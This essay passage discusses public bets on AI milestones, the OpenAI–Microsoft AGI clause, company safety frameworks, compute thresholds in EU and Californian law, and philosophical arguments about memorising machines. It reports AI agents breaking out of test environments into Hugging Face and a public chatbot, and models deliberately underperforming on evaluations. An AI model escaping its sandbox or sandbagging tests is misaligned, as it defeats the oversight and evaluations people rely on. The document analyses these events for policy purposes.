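In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The bet includes a plan for running the test. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

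Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), a committee chooses three judges and three people to compete with the machine. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours. The judges then say which candidates they think are human, and rank all four from least to most human. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human and get a median rank at least as high as those of two of the three people.

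These rules meet most of the objections to Jones and Bergen's experiment, which used short, casual chats. GPT-4.5, which used a terse persona, would have had great difficulty passing as human for two hours with a judge who asked about its childhood. But the rules call for only three judges, so one judge's mistake can change the result.

The rules have already stopped one premature claim. In 2014, the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil had an obvious interest in agreeing, but *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he posted a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot and found it lacking. He also expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. He would have looked foolish claiming victory on an easier test than the one he had accepted twelve years earlier.

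The bet is still open, and no machine appears to have taken the full test. In September 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020). In a separate forecast, the median date for an AI to pass a "long, informed, adversarial" test was April 2029, which implies only a little over a 50 percent chance by 2030. The forecasters may have thought the bet's rules were easier, but the two groups also differed, with 524 people forecasting the bet and 174 the other test.

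### Caplan and Barnett

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest midterm exam in labour economics, and it got a D. Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like "a mass hysteria". Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, bet against him. By 30 January 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett selects. Barnett wins if it gets an A on at least five.

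Caplan is both a party to the bet and its referee, since he writes the exams and marks the answers. This is a bad arrangement in principle, but he had a reputation to protect. A 2023 Guardian article about him was headlined *This economist won every bet he made on the future*.

GPT-4 came out two months later. Barnett gave it the same exam and, trying to grade as strictly as Caplan, awarded it an A. He warned that the margin was small and that he was not yet sure of winning the bet. One of Caplan's readers ran the exam again, and GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, subtitled "When the answers change, I change my mind", Caplan admitted to "no small dismay".

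Caplan first suspected that his blog post about the exam had got into the model's training data. Friends assured him that there was no new training data, but he ran a better check by giving the model an unpublished exam, his autumn 2023 midterm for another course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that the model scored 74 out of 90, when 50 was enough for an A.

The bet formally runs until 2029, and Caplan does not appear to have announced a payment. Years before that deadline, he changed his mind about what AI could do in an exam, but this does not show that he also changed his mind about AI's importance.

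His later bet with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives some idea. Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, agreed to pay $5,000 if the world economy becomes at least four times its 2024 size, or at most half of it, in any year by the end of 2044. Otherwise he wins $1,000. Quadrupling in twenty years would take average growth of about 7 percent a year. Caplan should accept these odds only if he thinks the chance of such an upheaval is less than one in six:

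1,000 / (1,000 + 5,000) ≈ 17 percent.

This is a rough guide to what he believes, because $1,000 in an ordinary world may be worth more to him than $5,000 in a world that AI has made four times richer. Still, he seems to think that AI can pass his exams but will probably not transform the economy within twenty years. These views are consistent, because getting an A in labour economics doesn't show that a student can run a firm. For the same reason, the exam bet was always a poor test of whether the enthusiasm was hysteria.

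Barnett had been on the other side of a similar dispute. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, describes a bet that he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu offered at even odds. They bet that no more than one of several milestones would occur by the start of 2026. The milestones included scores above 80 percent on every subject in MMLU and above 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. On the Manifold page, a bettor explains that his timelines had been "simply too long" and that he had not noticed that existing trends would reach the milestones in time. He gave up his general belief in longer timelines along with the bet, which was easier for him because the milestones tracked what he had been wrong about.

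### Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on a longer list. Under the terms that Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published, AI must be able to do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and answer questions about it.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its characters and their motives.
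3. Write engaging short biographies without making things up.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
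10. Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges will decide the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds, Brundage should bet only if he is at least 91 percent confident. In January 2025, the 54 people forecasting on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave Brundage a 17 percent chance of winning.

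The list combines two standards, because Marcus had proposed some of the tasks as criteria for AGI and others as criteria for AI that matches leading humans. Readers of Marcus and Brundage complained that tasks seven to nine demand more than general intelligence, since hardly anyone can do them. These three tasks largely decide the bet, because an AI that did the other seven perfectly would still be one task short.

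We would therefore learn little from a win for Marcus, because AI might fail to write an Oscar-caliber screenplay and still do everything on the list that an educated adult can do. We would learn much more from a win for Brundage, because AI would have to succeed at something that very few people achieve. On the same Metaculus page, forecasters gave a 99 percent chance that AI would understand novels before 2030, and 90 percent for the mathematical proofs.

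The bet remains open. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it could learn some new video games quickly, though the games in that test are much simpler than most that people buy. The judges will have more trouble with "Pulitzer-caliber". Two good critics can disagree about whether a novel deserves a prize, and a written criterion that uses the phrase leaves the panel to settle that disagreement.

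### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI" technologies, so Microsoft would lose access to newer technology once OpenAI had AGI. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, this limit was meant to keep Microsoft from misusing AGI. The contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract's definition of AGI was almost the same as the one in OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

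OpenAI's own board would decide when that had happened, using a definition with no pass mark. A lawyer told VentureBeat that such a decision would often be unusual for a board, but that this board owed its duty to the mission of providing safe and beneficial AGI. Even so, OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration, because it would no longer have to share its technology with Microsoft.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly made the definition more concrete in 2023. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the news site The Information found documents under which OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024.

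Many people rightly found this absurd as a definition of intelligence. A narrow advertising system might earn $100 billion, and a general system might earn nothing if its owner gave it away. But the measure made commercial sense because it ensured that investors could get their promised return before OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access.

The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with other contracts that depend on uncertain events. Investors in catastrophe bonds lose money after a disaster, and these bonds have moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. A wind gauge can record a storm that damages nothing, but the parties accept such errors because they prefer a quick answer to a long argument about losses. Buyers of biotech companies promise extra payments if American regulators approve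 a drug by a certain date.

Profit differs from wind speed because OpenAI could influence it by spending more on research or changing its prices. The reported wording also concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so the companies could have disagreed about future earnings.

### The panel and its short life

In October 2025 the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI's board. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The new agreement also reduced what depended on the answer, and the companies amended it again six months later, as OpenAI (2026) announced:

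| Microsoft's right | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Sale of access to OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's cloud | Until AGI | Ended |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
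| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, whatever the technology does, up to a total cap |

The panel would have prevented OpenAI from declaring AGI merely to stop paying Microsoft. Quartz (2026) puts OpenAI's payments at 20 percent of revenue, or $2 billion on every $10 billion of sales. But under the agreement as announced, the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could have done nothing if OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet.

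The announcement did not name the panel's members or explain how the companies would choose them. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been met had not changed, but they did not say what the definition was. The criteria may have been clear to the two companies, but they could not serve as a public test because outsiders could not tell whether the experts would judge economic work, profits or something else.

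Neither company's leader seemed to find AGI a useful concept. The Decoder notes that Altman had called it "not a super useful term" two months before signing the agreement. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point. Defining it then, instead of in advance, would let OpenAI choose the pass mark after it knew what its system could do.

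The companies dropped the AGI condition from the revenue payments on 27 April 2026, two months after confirming that the definition still stood. In the new agreement the payments continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", which removed the main financial reason for declaring AGI or disputing a declaration. Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied, as did Directions on Microsoft (2026), which advises Microsoft's customers. The announcement did not explicitly say so, and it left open whether the panel still had any role in Microsoft's access to research.

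Astra came out four months later, apparently without a formal declaration. At the launch, Greg Brockman spoke of an AGI era but sidestepped the question of whether OpenAI was declaring AGI. Under the October terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted a clearer answer. OpenAI would have had to decide whether to submit Astra to the panel, and the panel would have had to rule on any submission. By September, little or no money depended on the term, so Brockman could use it loosely.

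### Who can cancel a promise

In all these cases, written rules made it harder to change the criteria afterwards. Kurzweil could not count a five-minute conversation as a win, and Caplan could not ask for a different subject after GPT-4 got an A. The bettors had also put their names to their predictions, which probably mattered more than the money to people who make a living from their opinions.

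The rules did much less to make people agree about intelligence. Caplan accepted the exam result but still doubted that AI would transform the economy. If Brundage loses because no AI has written a great novel, he will have to pay but will have no reason to conclude that AI lacks general intelligence.

The parties to a written agreement can also cancel it if they all consent. Microsoft and OpenAI were able to drop the AGI condition because both preferred certainty about payments to a future dispute. Nobody else had a right to object, even though the clause had begun as a limit on who could control a very powerful technology. Kapor and Kurzweil could likewise call off their bet if they both wanted to.

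The parties' ability to cancel an agreement by mutual consent matters little when only their own money is at stake, but much more when a company has promised to stop selling a dangerous product once the product passes a test. The company and its investors may all want to cancel that promise when it starts to cost them money. Someone the cancellation would harm, or a regulator acting for them, would need the power to block it.

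## Capability thresholds that are tied to action

OpenAI and Microsoft could drop the AGI clause from their contract because nobody else was a party to it. Several AI companies have made similar promises to the public. Their safety frameworks name abilities that would make a model dangerous and state what the company will do once a model has one. The European Union and some American states have also set numerical thresholds that trigger legal duties. In 2026 an OpenAI model reached the highest level in the company's framework, so we can compare what OpenAI had promised with what it did.

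### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, Caplan's opponent in the bet on economic growth, described the general idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Under an if-then commitment, if an AI model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place. The developer therefore needs a test for the capability, and has to hold the model back if the safeguards are not ready. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, also credits METR, the researcher Paul Christiano and the British government with developing the idea.

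Suppose the capability is helping a beginner make a known biological weapon. The developer tests whether its model gives much more help than a beginner could get elsewhere. If it does, the developer must train the model to refuse such requests, and must also protect the model from theft, because a thief could retrain it to stop refusing.

Karnofsky's main argument for such commitments was that people can accept them without agreeing on whether the danger is near. Someone who thinks no model will help with weapons before 2050 can sign because they expect the commitment to require nothing of them for decades, while someone who expects such a model next year gets the safeguards in time. They also don't have to decide whether the model is AGI. By mid-2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this sort, and sixteen companies had said they would. *A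 Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) followed up with six capabilities that might deserve such commitments.

But a company can easily make such a promise if it doesn't expect to have to keep it. We learn how serious the company was only when one of its models gets close to the threshold and the safeguards start to require time and money.

### What OpenAI had promised

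OpenAI published its first framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December 2023. It called itself a "living document", so the company had reserved the right to change it from the start. The updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was in force when OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra. It covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

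For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI had to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified the safeguards required for a Critical model.

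The threshold for AI research shows how hard it is to write a good trigger. One sign that a model is Critical is that it amounts to a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and people could argue for years about whether a model fits that description. The second sign, which is much more exact, is that OpenAI makes improvements as large as the one from its model o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024, or about four weeks, and keeps up this pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made about fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate before it had to stop under the second sign.

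The 2025 version was looser than its predecessor in some ways. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Now it would release a model rated High if it had suitable safeguards. The two rules may differ less than they seem to, since safeguards can reduce the risk that a capable model presents.

OpenAI also allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and admit publicly what it was doing. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the rival's.

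A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical thresholds. The framework described safeguards for High models at length, but for Critical models it included only a halt and a plan to work out the rest. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model".

OpenAI also does its own judging. According to its summary of the changes, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. A board committee oversees the process. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The company disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

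### Astra reaches the Critical level

In July 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was already tightening its security when Astra's test results came in.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
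| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities available only to selected testers |

The first announcement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), came the day after the company reached its conclusion. OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent.

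OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If the monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise. It stopped a good deal of work, wrote stricter rules, and restarted the large run only once those rules were in place. It did not cite a rival's model as a reason to lower its safeguards. It also does not seem to have weakened the framework to let Astra through.

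A critic can reply that OpenAI never fully halted, as the framework called for. OpenAI continued the parts of Astra's training that already met the new rules by 18 August. It also restarted its largest run four days before it declared Astra Critical, so the strictest rule never formally applied while that run was on hold. If OpenAI had made the declaration on 7 August, continuing any of the training would have been much harder to justify.

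The framework's wording can't settle this dispute. The halt was to last only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decided what was adequate. It could therefore have ended the halt almost immediately without breaking its commitment.

OpenAI also did not update the framework before it had a Critical model, though it had said it expected to. In August it was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No new version appears to have come out by early December, three months after OpenAI released its first Critical model, and the framework still did not specify what safeguards such a model needs.

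OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made twenty would get past the refusals at least once about 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.915^20). OpenAI therefore also relies on other safeguards, such as software that watches for misuse and tighter limits on suspicious accounts. But the company did not say what refusal rate would have been too low, so outsiders can't tell whether it would ever have judged the safeguards inadequate.

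Later in September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Relaying TechCrunch's reporting, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) connects this pause with a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. No capability threshold seems to have required this pause, and the Hugging Face break-in had helped cause the earlier pause. Once a model has broken out of its test environment, a company has much less to debate than when it is judging whether a model could, which can take weeks.

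### Why testers say they "cannot rule out" a capability

The phrase OpenAI used on 7 August is common in safety testing. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, although it had not established that the model could.

One cause is that a threshold describes harm in the real world, while a test can only approximate it. Testers won't recruit beginners to try building a biological weapon with a model's help, so they ask the model about parts of the process and judge whether good answers mean it could help a beginner build one. Hacking is easier to test because experts can safely attack copies of real software, which is probably why OpenAI needed only 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer. In tests led by experts, Astra found and exploited previously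 unknown flaws in well-protected software, which was stronger evidence than its full marks on ExploitBench.

Failures are also weaker evidence than successes. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task one time in twenty still has about a one-in-five chance of failing thirty times in a row (0.95^30). A criminal who ran the same model a hundred times would almost certainly succeed at least once, and might also find better instructions or tools than the testers did. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

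A model might also underperform deliberately. Under the framework, testers then either find a method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautiously high result. Either way, careful testers will find it very hard to say that a capable model is below a threshold.

OpenAI sets scores in advance, which it calls "indicative thresholds". A score above a threshold only suggests that the model may be dangerous, and the Safety Advisory Group then considers all the evidence. This protects against a faulty benchmark, but it also means that nobody outside OpenAI can tell from a score what the company must do.

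The phrase "cannot rule out" also suits companies, because it lets them take some precautions without triggering the full response. Under the earlier rule for acting under uncertainty, p > C / (C + L), a larger response requires a higher probability of danger. If the possible harm L is 100 and the loss C from a short pause is 5, a company should pause once the probability of danger is above about 5 percent. If the loss from an open-ended halt is 100, the company should wait until the probability is above 50 percent. "Cannot rule out" is a good enough reason for the pause, but a company facing the halt will want much stronger evidence before it declares that the test has been passed.

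### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories, with stronger protections required for more dangerous models. If Anthropic's models became too capable for its existing protections, it would pause training until it had strengthened those protections enough. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency.

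The first serious test came in May 2025, when Anthropic announced ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 requires the company to make it hard for outsiders to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Days before the announcement, Anthropic had narrowed this requirement so that it no longer covered theft by some sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process the weights.

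A company can have good reasons for such a change. Protecting a model from the people who run it is extremely difficult, and criminals outside the company may be the more pressing threat. But Anthropic changed the requirement just before the company had to meet it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had learned that the old requirement was unreasonable or had failed to meet it.

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version puts more weight on published safety goals and risk reports.

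Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company may do no good. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would build the most advanced models, and Anthropic would have less money and influence to use for safety. Supporters of the change also thought governments had shown much less interest in slowing AI than supporters had hoped in 2023. Anthropic's chief executive makes a similar argument about countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

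Critics reply that in 2023 everyone could foresee competition. The advance promise was meant to bind the company when rivals were close and stopping would hurt, but the new policy lets it continue under those same conditions. Some also think that people concerned about AI should have worked on laws to slow it down directly instead of on such pledges.

Anthropic is right that a lone pause might achieve little, but the new condition makes a joint pause no more likely. Suppose two companies are a month apart and each promises to pause only if it has a large lead. Neither does, so both continue, even if both believe their models are dangerous. If each had promised to pause as long as the other did, both could stop without falling behind. They would need a way to check on each other, but they would have a reason to look for one.

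In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a model, though not because of a test result. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company wanted time to protect its weights better and improve the model's behaviour, and said it would wait longer if that work was not good enough by January. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic's willingness to lose six weeks is evidence that it takes the risks seriously, but it had never promised to delay, so nobody could have held it to doing so.

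### A number in the law

The European Union's AI Act has a much simpler trigger. If a developer uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

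A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of pieces of text it trains on. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion pieces of text needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the line. With 20 trillion pieces, the same model needs 1.2 × 10^25 and is over it.

Legislators could agree on a number like this partly because a developer can work it out before training starts, without choosing interrogators or arguing about a test harness. A model also can't lower it by deliberately underperforming. People who disagreed about whether machines can think could still agree on how much computing a company had used. The number also applied to only a few companies at first, and their new duties did not require them to stop anything.

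But computing is an input, and it predicts a model's capability only roughly, as engine size predicts how much fuel a car burns. A developer could waste 10^25 operations on poor data and get a mediocre model, while another could train a smaller model very well on dangerous material. A model can also do better by reasoning for longer after training, as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, without any change in the number of operations used to train it.

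The number also becomes less useful as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, the computing needed would halve three times. A developer could then match a model that had needed 10^25 operations with 1.25 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

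Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem, because more companies can afford to cross the threshold with ordinary models. The Commission will miss more of the efficient but dangerous models if it raises the threshold to keep the list short, and will list many more harmless ones if it lowers the threshold to catch them. The law lets the Commission change the threshold as technology improves, and also lets it designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence. Designating models this way avoids relying on computing alone, but someone then has to judge the model's abilities again.

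California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The law largely lets each company decide which capabilities count as dangerous and which safeguards to use, but the state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

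In principle, this turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less in the legally binding document. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). It kept its older Preparedness Framework, which it says includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. If the promise to halt work on a Critical model appears only in the voluntary document, OpenAI may face no penalty for breaking it. The Californian law also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

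### What made companies act

In all these cases, companies acted most readily when the action was temporary and they could choose its size. OpenAI lost two weeks on some of its training and limited Astra's best hacking abilities to selected customers. Anthropic lost at least six weeks, and no company permanently gave up a product. Small actions can still be worthwhile, particularly if a company uses the time to fix its security, but we can infer little from them about what the company would do if it could not fix the problem.

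The legal duties triggered by compute thresholds apply whether or not a company is worried, and they have produced documents that outsiders can read. The documents are useful, but writing them takes little effort. Neither law names a capability at which a developer must stop, so neither has shown that a government can enforce a halt.

In all of these cases, the companies decided for themselves whether their models had crossed a threshold and whether their safeguards were good enough, so we can't tell from these cases what an outside judge would do. Two proposals of 30 November 2026 would change part of this arrangement.

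In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that AI developers agree on a series of capability thresholds. Before passing each one, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people could still monitor the model reliably. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

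OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads n pieces of text and gives the i-th piece a probability of pᵢ before seeing it. Its perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct piece a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Altman and Brockman call this measure their "closest approximation of model IQ". They would use it alongside other tests but have not proposed any numbers.

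Perplexity is more closely related to ability than the amount of computing is, and a developer can't hide an improvement in it by training more efficiently. But InfoCom reports that Pachocki admits that figures from different companies are hard to compare, and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. For example, with the Standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 24 points to its ARC-AGI-3 score, although its perplexity on a given text would have been the same. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures over time, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

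In his essay of the same day, Dario Amodei does give that job to somebody else. Under his five principles for legislation, as Mynavi News lists them, a government agency or an approved third party would test and audit the most advanced models. The authorities could block the release, training or internal use of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities. A developer would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the authorities could extend the wait.

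The waiting period may be the most practical of these ideas, because a fixed delay limits what a company loses and is easy to check. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version, during which it can still use the new model for safety research. That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. He may well think that Anthropic can wait longer only if its rivals have to wait too. Lawmakers would still have to define "much more capable", and companies could argue about that definition as they now argue about AGI.

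Federal legislation in the United States had largely stalled by then. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected this to change once the Democrats took control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House might resist. Others want a much stricter law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and wants to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". Even a ban would require someone to test whether a model was that powerful, and the company that built it would have a strong incentive to say it was not.

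## When it is justified to revise a test after it has been passed

A company whose model crosses a threshold has an incentive to argue that the test was bad, and sometimes it will be right. People learned something about chess from Deep Blue's win, and OpenAI's engineers found real faults in SWE-bench Verified. Banning all revisions would force governments and companies to keep acting on tests they knew were broken, but there would be little point in agreeing on a test in advance if anyone could revise it whenever they disliked the result.

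Revising a test after a machine has passed it is justified if people have learned that the test does not measure what they thought it did, but not if they have learned only that a machine can pass it. It is hard to tell which has happened, because in both cases people say that the test never showed real intelligence.

### Does it matter how a machine passed?

People who reject a pass often argue that the machine passed by a method nobody had foreseen. Roitblat (2025) explains in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that a system with general intelligence would pass the test, but passing doesn't prove that a system has it, because a method that works only on that test would get the same score.

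One of Roitblat's examples shows why the method matters. Two red squares at opposite corners are cut off a checkerboard with 32 black and 32 red squares, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62. A program could try every arrangement and report that none works. A person might notice that each domino covers one black and one red square, so dominoes can't cover 32 black squares and only 30 red ones. Both answers are right, but the person can give the same answer at once for a board with a million squares, while the program has to start again.

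The opposing view is that any method looks unimpressive once we understand it. In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, Scott Alexander imagines an AI that invents a slightly better jet engine. Its makers train it on past technologies, have it generate a million ideas and filter out the bad ones. Everyone says the result is meaningless, even though a human engineer also learns from old designs and throws away most of her ideas.

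The method a machine uses to pass a test matters when it is evidence of what else the machine can do. Trying every arrangement of dominoes is a poor sign of ability because it fails on larger boards, not because it is dull. If the AI that designed the jet engine could also design good bridges and pumps, the dullness of its method would not be an objection.

*The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (McPherson, 2021) criticized single-task tests, such as making coffee, by warning that people might later "downgrade" some tasks they had thought required general intelligence. Downgrading a task is reasonable if the machine that does it turns out to be unable to do much else.

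### Block's memorising machine

The best-known argument that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence is in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which imagines a machine built to pass a one-hour Turing test. Its programmers store every possible conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. Each time the interrogator types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line from it.

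The machine would pass the test, but Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever pun it makes is one that its programmers thought of. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

Block accepted that a machine could be intelligent without working as people do. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians who traded with us and enjoyed our films unintelligent because their minds worked differently. He also denied that he was giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. Suppose Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He seems brilliant, but people stop thinking so once they learn his method.

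In reply to the objection that nobody could build his machine, Block argued that it only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. By his own rough estimate, an hour's test would require 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

That reply makes the argument less useful to anyone who has to interpret a real result. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, agrees that such a machine is conceivable but argues that a short test would expose any real one. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, while a real machine has limited memory. Shieber estimated that the whole universe could hold at most about 10^200 bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2^n different passages of n characters, and

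2^n = 10^200 when n is about 670.

That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. In a longer test, a memory the size of the universe could not hold a reply to everything the interrogator might say. Even if the universe could hold 10^1000 times as much information as he estimated, the test would need only about 800 words.

Repeating the test makes it unlikely that a machine will pass by luck. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible lines of questioning. If interrogators choose 100 of them at random, the chance that it responds sensibly to more than 75 is less than 1 in 500. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, also took into account how long signals take to travel, which further shortened the test needed to rule out a memorising machine. In his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*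 (2015), he says that such a machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds.

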